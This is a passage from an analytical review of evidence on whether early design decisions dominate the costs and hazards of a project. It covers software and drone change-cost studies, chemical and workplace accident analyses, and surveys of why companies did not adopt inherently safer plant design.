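| Concept freeze to design freeze | 75 | 28% | 7.4 | 52.7% |
| Design freeze to production approval | 27 | 22% | 2.9 | 10.1% |
| After production approval | 16 | 0% | 1.0 | 3.7% |

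Early activities were about twice as likely to contain an error as later ones, but the abstract reports no significant difference in how often errors occurred. This is probably because the totals were similar, with 32 errors from before the concept freeze and 26 from after it, even though the early errors came from far fewer activities.

The multiplier of 13 is the work needed to correct a concept error when the company found it, divided by the work needed if the company had found it at once. In their conclusion, however, Tan and colleagues present it as the ratio between the cost of changing early decisions and the cost of changing later ones, which they give as five in their abstract. From the figures in their table, the ratio of early to later costs is about 1.8 (13.0/7.4) for errors from the main design stage and about 4.5 (13.0/2.9) for errors from the stage after it.

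A designer deciding whether to act now or wait needs to know how much work a delay would add. With k = 13, the 1/k threshold is about 8%, but the added work depends heavily on the length of the delay. Correcting a concept error took 2.9 times as much work if the company found the error before the design freeze, and 15.1 times as much if the company found it between the freeze and production approval.

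For errors found after production approval, the multiplier fell slightly, to 12.0, because the company often declined to fix them, not because the aircraft had become easier to change. Instead, the company revised the requirement, accepted that the aircraft did not comply and changed how people operated it. It left nine of the 58 errors unresolved because of the cost. Of the 49 it corrected, 13 required new certification as well as new drawings. Averages like these understate the cost of late changes because they leave out repairs that were too expensive to attempt. If an unrepaired error were a hazard, operators would have to control it for as long as the aircraft flew.

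Tan and colleagues conclude that their results support the 80% rule because decisions made before the design freeze accounted for 86% of the total. But the design freeze comes at the end of detailed design, and the concept stage alone accounted for about a third. Concept-stage activities accounted for 8.6 units of work and expected rework each, compared with 3.1 in the main design stage. This difference is a good reason to take extra care over early decisions, but that is a much weaker claim than the one about the conceptual flowsheet.

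The errors were expensive mainly because the company found them late. It found only eight of the 58 before the concept freeze and 43 after the design freeze, including 24 found only in service. For example, designers chose a payload that was too heavy for the range they wanted, and could not confirm the conflict until later. Without a prototype or a better model, more careful thought at the concept stage might not have revealed such errors.

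The study's evidence all comes from one company. The calculation gives short and long activities equal weight, and a missed requirement does not necessarily endanger anyone. The study is still the closest of these to a chemical project, because the product it follows from concept to service is physical and needs certification.

### Boehm's curve and 171 software projects

The best-known curve for the cost of changes comes from software. Barry Boehm, an American software engineer, published an early version in 1976 and a fuller one in his 1981 book *Software Engineering Economics*, with data from IBM, TRW, GTE and Bell Labs. On large systems, a requirements error could cost around 100 times as much to fix late in a project as at the start, but the curve for small projects was much flatter. According to *Mitigating Risks in Software Development through Effective Requirements Engineering* (2023),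 Boehm and Victor Basili later put the ratio at about 100 to 1 for problems found after delivery, and closer to 5 to 1 for small, non-critical systems.

In *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016) examined the claim that errors cost more to fix the later they are addressed, and traced nearly every later citation they found to Boehm's book or his related work. They identified only nine sources with data from real projects, and could not get the original figures to check them. A 2004 paper on NASA projects listed nine entries as studies of the cost of errors, but Menzies and colleagues found that only Boehm's book used real project data and that four entries were fictitious examples. Even so, practitioners in a small survey agreed more strongly with the rule that requirements errors are cheapest to fix early than with any of ten other rules about software.

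Menzies and colleagues then tested the claim on 171 projects from 2006 to 2014, which included banking systems, medical devices and engineering design tools. The median project lasted about two months and had a team of six. Developers logged the stages at which each error arose and was removed, and the time they spent. The researchers divided the time spent on each review or test by the number of errors fixed in it. The table gives some of the median times in minutes. A unit test covers one piece of a program, an integration test covers several pieces together and a system test covers the whole.

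| Origin of the error | First review | Unit test | Integration test | System test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | 13 | 10 | 33 | 24 |
| Design | 11 | 11 | 17 | 13 |
| Code | 10 | 12 | 14 | 13 |

No increase in the data set was close to a hundredfold, and only one was statistically significant. Errors from the planning stage took 8 minutes to fix in a requirements review and 24 minutes in a unit test. The method of counting should, if anything, have exaggerated the time needed for late fixes, because a slow test that finds few errors gives a high time per error.

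The results of Menzies and colleagues are strong evidence against a universal exponential rise in fix times with delay, but much weaker evidence that delay has no effect. In integration tests, requirements errors took the longest to fix and coding errors took the least time, as Boehm's theory predicts, but fix times varied so much that the researchers could not distinguish these differences from chance.

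All 171 projects used the Team Software Process, a method that the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University developed and promotes. Two of the four researchers worked at the institute. Under this method, developers check their own work against a list of their usual mistakes, and then colleagues inspect it. Teams removed 44% of their errors before they began coding. Hillel Wayne, who writes the software newsletter Computer Things, cites the use of this "heavyweight" process as a reason for caution. The researchers reply that the process mostly improves how teams record their work, and doubt that it could eliminate a problem as common as Boehm's curve suggests.

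However, early checking could itself explain the flat curve. Menzies and colleagues describe a missile defence system with a million lines of code, in which changes to the design took only about twice as much effort as changes made during coding and testing. Boehm attributed this to a process that had dealt with the main risks in the architecture first. If he is right, a manager who skipped that early work because of the flat curve could make late changes harder.

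The sample also provides little evidence about serious errors. About a quarter of the fixes were changes to documentation, the analysis did not separate severe errors from trivial ones, and the typical fix took around ten minutes. The sample also did not cover anything after delivery. Menzies and colleagues point out that the older studies reported steep cost rises before delivery too, so some sign of a rise should have appeared in their own data. But the pattern may be different for errors that reach customers. *On the costs and profit of software defect prediction* (2019) found no general evidence on what such errors cost, only anecdotes in which some were extremely expensive and others very cheap.

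Most responses have been commentary, with no comparable new measurements. Never Work in Theory's *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (2021) accepts that better data should change people's minds, but its author was unsure how widely the finding applied. The four undergraduate textbooks the author still owned all taught the exponential curve. The curve has also spread to new fields. *Early-Stage Quality Assurance in Annotation Pipelines Is More Cost-Effective Than Late-Stage Validation* (2026) applies it to labelling data for machine learning and cites Boehm's book in support.

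### What makes a late change expensive

That paper on data labelling gives three conditions for early correction to be worthwhile: errors must carry over from one stage to the next, finding them late must cause more rework than finding them early, and people must be able to detect them early. The drone programmes met the first two conditions, but people often could not detect the errors early. In the software projects, errors carried over, but finding them late caused little extra rework. Three features of the products help explain this difference.

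Early decisions most obviously fix later costs when the product is physical. A developer can edit a line of code and send the new version to every user, but a manufacturer may have to replace its tooling and repair each unit it has sold. According to a 1996 report, fixing a design defect at the copier maker Ricoh cost $35 during design and $690,000 in the field. That is nearly 20,000 times as much, though one example can't establish the ratio for a typical defect.

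Outside approval adds to the cost of even a small change. More than a quarter of the corrected drone errors required recertification. A software team with no regulator may only need to rerun its tests, but teams that write software for aircraft or medical devices don't have this advantage.

The third feature is how many other decisions depend on the original one. *Mitigating Risks in Software Development through Effective Requirements Engineering* suggests that costs should rise most once an error is part of a system's architecture, its contracts or the data it already holds, though it calls this a judgement, not a measurement. Menzies and colleagues make a similar exception. They think the basic design of an aircraft carrier may still follow Boehm's curve, but teams can quickly revise the software for its radar displays if the connections between the two are well defined.

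Designers can make some later changes cheaper by planning for them. Ulrich told Wharton Magazine that Sony built its Walkman from three separate groups of components and could offer more than 200 models with only three tape mechanisms. Polaroid instead combined dozens of functions of its Spectra camera in a few complicated moulded parts. The moulds cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, but each camera was cheap to make, and the strategy worked for about 20 years. When customers wanted more variety, Polaroid had to change its products and the way it developed them.

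The drone programmes are probably a better guide to chemical plants than two-month software projects, because a plant has expensive equipment, needs permits and depends heavily on its chemistry. The programmes do not give a single multiplier for the whole plant, because the cost of a late change varies so much within it. An engineer may be able to change an alarm setting in an afternoon, but not the process route. AI systems may show a similar contrast between editing a model's instructions and retraining it.

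## What accident records show about when design errors are made

Few of the errors in the cost studies endangered anyone. Accident reports are a more direct test of the case for early design because they concern hazards that caused harm. If a plant's worst hazards follow mainly from its product and chemistry, many accidents should trace back to the concept stage. The most detailed study of the timing of design errors in chemical plants attributed about a quarter of them to the concept stage and hardly any to research.

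Kidam and Hurme (2012), in *Design as a contributor to chemical process accidents*, studied 284 accidents from the Failure Knowledge Database, a Japanese collection of accident reports. They chose it because most of the reports include technical details, such as flow diagrams and layouts, that help reveal design errors. Each accident involved piping, a reactor, a process vessel, a storage tank, separation equipment or heat transfer equipment. They found at least one design error in 224 of the accidents (79%). These 224 accidents had 526 design errors in total, an average of 2.35 each. They then assigned each error to a stage of the project.

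| Stage | Errors | Share | Most common kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 26 | 5% | Process conditions (13), chemical reactivity (13) |
| Preliminary engineering | 116 | 22% | Process conditions (55), chemical reactivity (54) |
| Basic engineering | 170 | 32% | Construction materials (43), layout (30) |
| Detailed engineering | 166 | 32% | Layout (57), protection against fire and explosion (46) |
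| Construction and start-up | 26 | 5% | Fabrication and installation (23) |
| Operation | 22 | 4% | Chemical reactivity (6), process conditions (5) |

In a typical reactivity error, designers overlooked how a substance would react with a contaminant or the heating fluid. Many of the layout errors in detailed engineering were dead ends in pipes. Basic and detailed engineering together account for 64% of all errors, and the concept stage (research and preliminary engineering) for 27%.

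### Few decisions, few errors

Kidam and Hurme recommend paying more attention to the early stages of design, even though these counts place most errors in basic and detailed engineering. They argue that chemists make few decisions during research, but those decisions settle the process route and operating conditions, so each one matters more. Early errors can also cause later ones, because engineers use the same reaction data to choose materials, cooling and relief systems.

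Both points are plausible, but the study measured neither. Kidam and Hurme count each error once, however much it contributed to the accident, and do not trace which errors led to others. For example, if a mistake about a reaction's temperature led to an undersized relief valve and an unsuitable steel, the accident would add one error to the early total and two to the later total. The table understates the importance of early errors if such chains are common, but the published counts do not show how common they are.

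Kidam and Hurme do offer one calculation in support of their view. They divide the number of errors in each stage by the number of error categories that occur in it:

preliminary engineering: 116 / 5 = 23.2

basic engineering: 170 / 10 = 17.0

detailed engineering: 166 / 10 = 16.6

The researchers take the peak in preliminary engineering as a sign that designers make many errors in a few fundamental choices. However, the number of categories depends on how the researchers divided up the errors, and it is not the number of decisions. If they had treated reactivity and process conditions as one category, the first figure would have been 29. The figure for research, the stage with the most fundamental choices, is only 13.

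To show that early decisions go wrong more often, a researcher would need to know how many decisions were made at each stage. Tan, Otto and Wood could estimate an error rate for the drone programmes because they had the company's schedule and could count the activities in each stage. Accident reports rarely contain this information.

### How Kidam and Hurme dated the errors

Kidam and Hurme had no record of when each error happened, so they inferred the stage from the type of error and the equipment, using a list of the tasks that designers normally carry out at each stage. An unsuitable construction material, for example, usually counts as a basic engineering error. They made some exceptions, and placed 12 of the 60 material errors in detailed engineering. Even so, the table partly describes how engineers usually divide up their work.

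The rule keeps the research count low. An error in reactivity or process conditions can count as a research error only if it involves a reactor. The same kind of error in a storage tank or distillation column normally counts as a preliminary engineering error, even if the chemists could have discovered the problem in the laboratory. Moving all 109 of these errors to research would raise the research total from 26 to 135, or 26% of all errors, and leave preliminary engineering with seven. The share for the whole concept stage would still be 27%, so that figure is more dependable than the 5% for research.

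Kidam and Hurme also date each error to the final decision. Designers often pick a material provisionally in preliminary engineering and confirm it in basic engineering. If Kidam and Hurme had dated the 43 material errors in basic engineering to the provisional choice, the concept stage's share of errors would have risen from 27% to 35%. Either date is defensible, because the provisional choice may have been the mistake, but the team could still have corrected it.

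An earlier Danish report shows how much the results depend on how errors are classified. Haastrup, writing for the Risø National Laboratory in 1984, found no errors in research and a much larger share in detailed design. Kidam and Hurme suspect that he looked at similar accidents from a different point of view. He might have classified a runaway reaction as a badly specified reactor, which is a late error, whereas they would blame inadequate study of the reaction, which is an early one. Both descriptions can be true of the same accident, so the stage assigned to the error depends on how far back the researcher traces its causes.

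### Errors in hindsight

The study uses a definition from a 1975 report by Taylor, also of Risø, under which a design error has occurred if someone changes the design or operating procedures after an incident. Kidam and Hurme apply it by looking for recommended changes in the accident report, leaving out those that address human and organisational failures. This is practical because accident reports usually list recommendations but seldom explain the original designers' reasoning.

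The definition makes no allowance for what those designers could have known. A plant that met every standard of its time can still be found to have a "design error" if investigators learn something new from an accident. The same plant might have no errors under another definition that Kidam and Hurme mention, which counts only features that prevent a design from performing to its specification. They also consider accidents that companies once blamed on bad weather to be design errors, because the designer should have planned for the worst case, a demanding standard that raises the count.

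This kind of hindsight can also miss errors, especially early ones. Someone investigating an accident at a working plant may well recommend another valve but will seldom recommend a different process route. Kidam and Hurme list the use of a hazardous feedstock among the typical safety issues of the research stage, yet none of their 11 error categories covers choosing an unnecessarily dangerous substance or storing too much of it. At Flixborough, for example, the Court of Inquiry blamed the temporary pipe, so a researcher relying on its findings would record an error in a plant modification, made during operation. The size of the inventory, which Kletz objected to and which dates from the concept stage, might not be recorded.

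Accident records also contain only the errors that got past design reviews. Kidam and Hurme cite an estimate by Taylor that existing review methods eliminate 80% to 95% of design errors. Suppose designers make 100 early errors and 100 late ones, and reviewers catch 95% of the early errors but only 80% of the late ones. Five early errors and 20 late ones would reach the finished plant, so late errors would look four times as common in the accident records. The real catch rates for each stage are unknown, but a HAZOP typically does not deal with mechanical errors and rarely finds errors in dimensions, both of which mostly arise after the concept stage.

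Kidam and Hurme acknowledge that their choice of accidents probably raised the overall figure of 79%, because they selected cases involving major equipment. Kidam analysed 364 chemical accident reports from the same database for his doctoral thesis, *Process Safety Enhancement in Chemical Plant Design by Exploiting Accident Knowledge*. If the 284 cases are a subset of these, the share across all 364 would still be 62% even if none of the other 80 involved a design error.

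### From 3% to 79%

Researchers in other industries have also estimated how often design contributes to accidents. Their results vary enormously, mainly because they asked different questions.

Even for chemical plants, published figures for design's role in accidents range from about 25% to 79%. Kidam and Hurme cite one study that found design was the primary cause of 52% of chemical accidents, and another that found it was one of several contributors in 70%. An HSE study of control-system failures across industry gives 59% and 71%. Kidam and Hurme's own earlier work found that design made up about a quarter of all contributors. These figures are compatible. If an accident has four causes and one is a design error, design contributed to the accident but made up only 25% of the contributors and may not have been the main one.

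Kinnersley and Roelen (2007), in *The contribution of design to accidents*, traced about 51% of aviation cases and 46% of nuclear cases to a root cause in design. This is a stricter test than whether design contributed at all, so the fairest comparison is with the 52% for chemical plants. On that basis, the chemical industry doesn't look unusual.

Behm (2006), in *An Analysis of Construction Accidents from a Design Perspective*, reviewed 450 American reports of deaths and disabling injuries among construction workers. He asked three questions about each one:

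- Did the permanent structure contribute to the accident, either by failing or by preventing the builders from using a temporary safety measure?
- Would a design suggestion from the existing literature have reduced the risk?
- Would any other change to the design have reduced it?

A "yes" to any of the three questions was enough to link an accident to design. Behm linked 151 of the 450 accidents (34%), including 15 that he marked "maybe". But he answered "yes" to the first question in only 14 cases (3%). Most of the links rest on the other two questions, which require only that a safer alternative exist. Some of the alternatives stretch the ordinary meaning of design. In 16 cases, one relevant suggestion was to print the local utility companies' names and telephone numbers on the drawings.

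Behm's results also depended on his sources. He linked 42% of the reports from a federal research programme on workplace deaths to design, but only 25% of those from state safety inspectors. He attributes the difference mainly to the researchers' fuller reports. However, most of the inspectors' reports were about injuries. He linked 15 of their 37 reports of deaths (41%) to design, almost the same share as in the research programme. Reports of deaths may contain more detail, as Behm suggests, or design may matter more in fatal accidents. He coded all the reports himself and recommended that a second person check them.

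### The Australian figures

Safe Work Australia's *Work-related fatalities associated with unsafe design of machinery, plant and powered tools* (2014) has a much lower headline figure, 12%. The study covers deaths between 2006 and 2011 that involved machinery, mobile plant such as tractors, powered tools, ladders or scaffolding, and excludes accidents on public roads. The analysts had enough information to judge 523 of the 639 deaths. They classed 63 (12%) as definitely related to design, 125 (24%) as possibly related and 335 (64%) as unrelated.

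The analysts counted a death as definite only if the documents mentioned or clearly implied a design problem. They may have missed some cases because they seldom had the safety inspectors' full reports, which the authorities usually withheld for legal and privacy reasons. The "possible" group includes deaths that an existing safety device might have prevented, even if such devices were uncommon when the manufacturer built the machine. Safe Work Australia concedes that this may seem unrealistic, but argues that owners could usually have fitted the devices to older machines. Much of the gap between 12% and the combined figure of 36% therefore depends on whether the reader faults a design for lacking a device that was uncommon at the time.

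In *The Role of Design Issues in Work-Related Fatal Injury in Australia*, Driscoll, Harrison and colleagues (2008) studied 210 deaths from 2000 to 2002. They judged that design was definitely or probably involved in 77 of them (37%). Including the 29 possible cases raises the share to 50%, and also excluding the 43 deaths they couldn't classify raises it to 63%. The coders agreed in 83% of cases before discussing their differences (kappa 0.63, compared with 0.81 in the drone study).

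| Study | Narrower count | Broader count |
|---|---|---|
| Kidam and Hurme, chemical accidents | 25% of all contributors (their earlier study) | 79% of accidents with at least one design error |
| Behm, construction accidents | 3% in which the permanent structure contributed | 34% in which a design change might have reduced the risk |
| Driscoll and colleagues, workplace deaths | 37% definite or probable | 63% with possible cases, excluding unclassified deaths |
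| Safe Work Australia, deaths involving equipment | 12% definite | 36% definite or possible |

The share of accidents linked to design also depends on the types of accident in the sample. Driscoll and colleagues linked design to 24 of the 27 deaths involving fixed machinery, but to only four of the 32 in which the main factor was the surroundings, such as the outdoor environment. A study that selects accidents by equipment, as Kidam and Hurme's did, is therefore likely to find a high share. Safe Work Australia compared its 36% with the earlier 63% and saw signs of some improvement, though it warned that its figures were only indicative. The comparison is weak evidence of a trend because the samples differ so much and the coding involves so much judgement.

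These comparisons don't show when the errors were made, so they cannot settle whether the concept stage matters most. In them, "design" also includes much add-on protection. The most common problems in the Australian studies were a lack of guards, roll-over protection and devices that cut off the current when it leaks to earth. Owners can often add these later. After one worker died in the rollers of a machine for making cardboard boxes, his employer fitted a guard and an interlock for about $6,000. Australian deaths from tractor roll-overs fell from 40 in 1989–92 to 17 in 2004–07, after a new standard for plant included roll-over protection.

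### What investigators recommended

Since Kidam and Hurme identify design errors from recommendations, their results depend on what investigators tend to recommend. In the 364 reports that Kidam analysed for his thesis, investigators proposed procedural changes in 53% of cases and inherently safer design in only 18%. The inherently safer measures most often made equipment more tolerant of errors or moderated operating conditions. Kletz's table placed error-tolerant equipment at the line-diagram stage, so even the 18% includes measures that designers could have left until after the concept stage.

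The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB), a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, has a somewhat stronger record. *An analysis of CSB investigation reports concerning the hierarchy of controls* (Amyotte, Macdonald and Khan, 2011) found more than 200 examples of safety measures in 63 of its reports, studies and bulletins. Of these, 36% were inherent, 8% passive, 14% active and 42% procedural. *CSB Investigation Reports and the Hierarchy of Controls* (Amyotte and Khan, 2018) repeated the analysis on 25 reports from December 2009 to May 2016, and procedural measures were again the most common. *Inherently Safer Design Protocol for Process Hazard Analysis* (Rayner Brown, 2020) states that 19% of the measures in this follow-up were inherent.

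The drop from 36% to 19% is hard to interpret. Rayner Brown describes both figures as shares of the Board's recommendations, but Amyotte and his co-authors describe counting examples in the reports, a looser category. They also conclude that the Board had increasingly recognised the value of inherent safety. That may be true despite the lower share, since a few reports with long lists of procedural measures would reduce the percentage even if the number of inherent ones did not fall. With only 25 reports in the second group, the mix of accidents could also have affected the percentage.

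Some inherent measures can be adopted after the concept stage. Amyotte and colleagues found that each of the four principles made up about a quarter of the inherent examples. Substitution can mean a new process route, but it can also mean a more corrosion-resistant steel, which is the lesson Rayner Brown draws from the 2012 fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery. The percentages don't distinguish between these two kinds of substitution.

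Procedural advice is even more common in investigations of everyday injuries. Behm and Powell (2014), in *SH&E Problem Solving*, examined 249 reports from seven organisations, mostly about accidents such as falls, cuts and strains. Nearly 88% recommended an administrative control, such as training or a new procedure. The share that recommended eliminating the hazard rose from 2% in reports from 2006 and earlier to almost 11% in those from 2008 onwards. On average, the investigators identified 1.05 failures and 1.3 solutions per accident, so most seem to have stopped at the first cause they found.

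Behm and Powell quote Kletz's explanation that investigators are usually close to the job and want to "get the plant back on line". A more favourable explanation is that the plant already exists, and a new procedure may be the only measure its owner can adopt quickly or at a reasonable cost. But the designers of the next plant, who can still choose its chemistry, may then learn little about alternatives from the report. Investigators could address both groups by making separate recommendations for the existing plant and for future ones.

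Investigators who look for earlier causes seem to recommend different remedies. When investigators in Behm and Powell's sample of reports identified a latent failure, meaning a weakness that designers or managers had built into the system, they were more likely to recommend an engineering control and less likely to recommend an administrative one. The influence could run either way, because an investigator who already has an engineering solution in mind may be more inclined to look for a fault in the design.

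## Surveys of why companies did not adopt inherently safer design

Accident reports seldom explain why a company chose one design over another. Since the early 1990s, several researchers have asked engineers, managers and safety specialists about this. According to Kletz and Amyotte, companies made much progress after Flixborough, particularly in cutting the quantities they stored, but less than advocates had hoped in the 1970s. Designers may never have thought of a safer alternative, or they may have considered one and rejected it. Training can help a designer who has never heard of the idea, but it does little for an engineer who knows the safer option and can't get approval for it.

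### Safety studies that started late

In the early 1990s HSE sponsored a pilot study of how companies dealt with safety when they designed plants. The researchers searched the literature and interviewed some chemical and nuclear companies. Mansfield and Cassidy report that the ideas behind inherently safer design appeared in only a few of the companies' design safety studies. Many of the studies began at the detailed design stage, when it was too late to change the process. Studies done earlier in the design process tended to look for hazards to control rather than for alternatives that would avoid them.

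Safety specialists knew of Kletz's ideas, but senior managers, designers and chemists generally did not. This gap mattered because chemists choose the process route. Ignorance was not the only obstacle, since some specialists had tried to introduce the approach and run into difficulties. Mansfield and Cassidy do not say how many companies took part, so their "few" and "many" are hard to interpret. In later European interviews, Mansfield and colleagues also found that specialists became involved late, but the two projects were not fully independent because Mansfield worked on both.

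Companies may also have used inherently safer designs without calling them that. Mansfield and Cassidy suspected that most existing examples were adopted for other reasons, such as cost. Kletz had a computer search done for "inherently safer design" and got few results, mainly his own papers, but he noted that indexers often miss abstract concepts. An engineer who replaced a large reactor with a small one to save money would probably not have described it as a safety measure, so surveys that ask about the term may underestimate the practice.

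### The distillation unit that few companies bought

Kletz explained the slow progress using the example of Higee, a device invented at ICI that distils liquids in a rotating packed bed. Edwards says it can reduce the inventory by a factor of 1,000. It could also halve the cost of distillation equipment, yet very few companies used it, and even ICI had few units.

Kletz gave three reasons why companies did not adopt Higee. Operating managers distrusted rotating equipment, although Higee turned no faster than the centrifuges they already considered reliable. Project managers saw a small saving and a large risk. For example, if distillation equipment made up 5% of the cost of a £100 million plant, halving its cost would save £2.5 million, but a fault in the new unit could delay the whole plant. Finally, many companies had reorganised around separate businesses and no longer had a central department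 that could pay for a first unit.

A large company might buy distillation equipment for many projects, but the first to try Higee would bear all the risk, while later ones would share the benefit. This helps to explain how a company could turn down a technology that would benefit it overall. Kletz suggested that the company as a whole should cover any unexpected costs of the first one or two units. He expected Higee to succeed eventually. By 2004, according to Edwards, it had been available for 20 years, and most of the few units in use were in China.

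### Trials inside three European firms

Ashford and Zwetsloot (1999), in *Encouraging Inherently Safer Production in European Firms*, tested whether firms would adopt safer options once someone had found them. They ran four trials with three firms:

- **Hoogovens**, a Dutch steelmaker, offered a plant that regenerated hydrochloric acid.
- **DSM**, a Dutch chemical company, offered the logistics department of its hydrocarbon unit.
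- **ELAIS**, a Greek maker of edible oils and fats, offered its existing plant in Athens and the design of a new refinery for edible oil.

Persuading firms to take part took considerable effort, so these three were probably more willing than most.

The teams found safer options in all four trials. Most would pay for themselves within one or two years, and at Hoogovens all nine options would do so within a year, "to everyone's surprise". The expected savings came mainly from less troubleshooting, fewer repairs and more time in production. Preventing accidents added little to the calculated benefit because accidents were already rare. Although these were early estimates, they suggest that the firms had missed profitable changes because nobody had looked for them.

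Hoogovens accepted all the serious options in principle and had begun to carry out some of them. DSM also adopted many. ELAIS thought highly of the options its consultants had found, but had not decided what to do with them by the end of the study. Ashford and Zwetsloot think participation explains much of the difference in adoption, since Dutch staff had helped to develop the options, while in Greece the consultants had done most of the work. Their explanation is plausible, but the Dutch plants also had recurring problems that managers wanted to solve, and their options were less radical. Four trials are too few to separate these explanations.

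Ashford and Zwetsloot also conclude that firms adopt options more readily early in a plant's life, but their trials provide little support for this. The only new plant was at ELAIS, where the firm had not decided, and both Dutch trials took place at working plants. However, the Dutch firms mostly made modest changes, which Ashford and Zwetsloot expect at existing plants, where managers easily reject fundamental changes.

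They use the example of a factory that makes metal screws. It can easily replace the flammable solvent that cleans the screws. A new electroplating process is harder to accept because it may alter the screws' appearance. The factory is least likely to change its core technology, the casting of the screws. An existing plant is therefore a much bigger obstacle to some changes than to others.

Ashford and Zwetsloot offer a reason why companies took up pollution prevention more readily than inherently safer design. A company that reduces its waste can measure the result and saves the cost of disposal, while one that removes the cause of a rare accident may see no difference for decades. Companies also don't pay the full social cost of injuries, so part of the benefit of preventing them goes to other people.

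### Sixty-three replies from 11 countries

Gupta and Edwards published a larger survey in 2002, which Edwards summarised two years later. They received 63 replies from 11 countries: 36 from industry, 24 from academics and 3 from regulators. All respondents had heard of inherently safer design, and 70% said they had used it, which surprised Edwards. Their examples included polymerisation, replacements for chlorine and the storage of liquefied petroleum gas. However, 75% were unfamiliar with inherent safety indices, and most of the academics and research organisations thought they had had little effect on industrial practice.

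Edwards calls the 100% awareness an improvement on Kletz's earlier estimate of 70%. But Gupta and Edwards surveyed safety practitioners, the group that already knew about the idea at the time of the HSE study. People interested in the subject were also more likely to reply, although Edwards counted only 15 known enthusiasts among the respondents. The survey therefore provides little evidence about chemists, project managers or company directors.

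Edwards, Foster and colleagues (2015) later cited the survey in *Inherent Safety* as evidence that inherent safety was common knowledge. Yet they also advised anyone leading a design workshop to begin by explaining what inherent safety is and why it matters. That advice comes from experience with engineers on real projects, so it may be a better guide than the survey to how well designers knew the idea.

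The 70% who reported using the approach may also have used it to very different degrees. An engineer who once replaced a solvent and a company that compared process routes on every project could both have answered yes. Edwards says that the level of activity varied and that inherently safer plants were still the exception.

### What "conservatism" includes

Gupta and Edwards also asked why people who knew about inherently safer design did not use it. Edwards sorted the 39 reasons they gave into three groups. He classed 25 (64% of the reasons) as conservatism, meaning that respondents were unconvinced of the benefits or preferred traditional methods. In another seven (18%), respondents said that the plant was already safe enough or that no regulation required a change. The last seven (18%) concerned a lack of suitable methods. Only about 19 respondents had never used the approach, so some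 people must have given several reasons, or people who had used it must have answered too. The percentages therefore do not show what share of companies held each view.

The conservatism group includes doubts about cost. A manager who rejects a design because the estimates show no saving is not necessarily conservative, even if the way companies prepare estimates makes them wrong. Edwards also reports that the most common single reason was the lack of a regulatory requirement. If he counted it among the same 39, it came up at most seven times, since its whole group has only seven. No other reason can then have come up more often, so the 25 "conservative" answers must cover at least four different reasons. Conservatism ranks first largely because Edwards grouped these answers together.

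He goes on to argue that conservatism had increased from 50% to 64%. The earlier figure comes from estimates that Kletz published in 1996. Edwards adjusted them to allow for greater awareness, which gave 29% for conservatism in design and management and 21% for pressures of cost and time. He seems to have divided by the 70% who were already aware, in which case Kletz's original figures would have been about 20% and 15%:

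20% / 0.7 ≈ 29%

15% / 0.7 ≈ 21%

This compares one engineer's estimates with a count of survey answers, so the two percentages do not measure the same thing. The sample is also small, at 39 reasons. Even if it were random, the margin of error would be about 15 percentage points, giving a range of 49% to 79%. The survey is not good evidence that industry had become more conservative.

The complaint that suitable methods did not exist is also ambiguous. Edwards lists six published methods for assessing inherent safety, but most respondents did not know of such indices, so some of those who complained may not have come across them. Others may have had good reason to complain, since Edwards accepts that many of the methods were untried, left out costs or took too long to use at the concept stage.

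### Good reasons to keep a familiar design

Edwards prefers the term "risk aversion" to "conservatism" and thinks it underlies almost all the obstacles. He means aversion to commercial risk, which can lead a company to accept a greater danger of accidents. In several of his examples, the people who kept the familiar design had sensible reasons.

One respondent described having to convince managers, make changes with reluctant staff and then risk losing the job if the results disappointed. Managers would take the credit for a success, "otherwise my neck will be on the block". Suppose a new design has a 90% chance of saving a company £1 million and a 10% chance of costing it £2 million. The expected gain is:

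(0.9 × £1 million) − (0.1 × £2 million) = £0.7 million

The company should try the design, but an engineer who gets no credit if it saves money and may be dismissed if it loses money has good reason not to propose it. Teaching the engineer more about inherent safety would not change that incentive.

Time was often as important as money. Edwards describes a contract manufacturer that had a fire and a major release of chlorine. It could have replaced its storage tank with equipment that generated chlorine on site, which would have been inherently safer. But installing this equipment would have taken longer than rebuilding the old system. The company feared losing its customers, so it put in another large tank of liquid chlorine.

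Drug companies face a stricter form of lock-in. They need small quantities of a new drug quickly for trials, so they make it in standard batch equipment. Regulators then approve the production process along with the drug. Changing the process would use up some of the time left on the patent, so the company usually scales up the process it used for the trials. By the time engineers design the full-scale plant, switching to a safer process may mean waiting for a new approval.

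Stanley Grossel, a designer who had worked in the industry since 1950, wrote in a 2003 letter that he quite often received a package of technology and instructions to design a plant for it. He recalled managers telling him that it was too late to change a hazardous process. He recognised the hazards, so the obstacle in his case was how late he joined the project, rather than ignorance.

The letter is one engineer's recollection, and the passage that Edwards quotes doesn't identify the plants or show whether a workable alternative existed in each case. But it fits the HSE study's finding that safety work started late. Grossel concluded that chemists should learn about inherently safer design because they devise the processes that engineers receive. Edwards adds that chemists often assume a plant will use stirred batch reactors because they work with stirred beakers in the laboratory. Such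 reactors often hold far more material for a given output than continuous ones.

### Later accounts from practitioners

Ellis wrote in *Making Facilities Safer by Design* (2014) that structured reviews of inherent safety had still not gained the acceptance that HAZOP had. He thought designers might be unaware of the subject, lack tools for it, or see little room for change when a company bought a standard or licensed design. Edwards and colleagues again blamed aversion to commercial risk and a focus on cost and schedule. Both papers are by consultants who were promoting workshops as a remedy, and they give professional opinions, not survey results.

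Rayner Brown surveyed industrial organisations for her 2020 thesis at Dalhousie University in Canada. The thesis includes seven sets of replies, from the chemical, oil and gas, manufacturing, consulting and agricultural sectors. One respondent had no comments on inherently safer design. Of the other six, two said their organisations had a protocol for considering it.

Rayner Brown identifies four main obstacles: the cost and schedule of projects, the difficulty of changing existing plants, lack of knowledge, and attachment to established designs. Five of the six respondents who commented mentioned cost. One from the oil and gas industry wrote that inherently safer design was "not usually the lowest cost option" and that tight schedules favoured traditional designs. This can be consistent with Ashford and Zwetsloot's earlier finding that most safer options would soon pay for themselves, because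 an option can cost more to build and still recover the extra money through lower maintenance. A project manager with a fixed construction budget may care only about the cost of building.

The other oil and gas respondent said that contractors' staff move on after a project and do not have to live with the plant. This respondent also found it very hard to get credit for inherently safer features in a hazard analysis, an obstacle that comes from the appraisal method itself. A manufacturer reported that aerospace standards approve particular chemical processes, much as drug regulators do.

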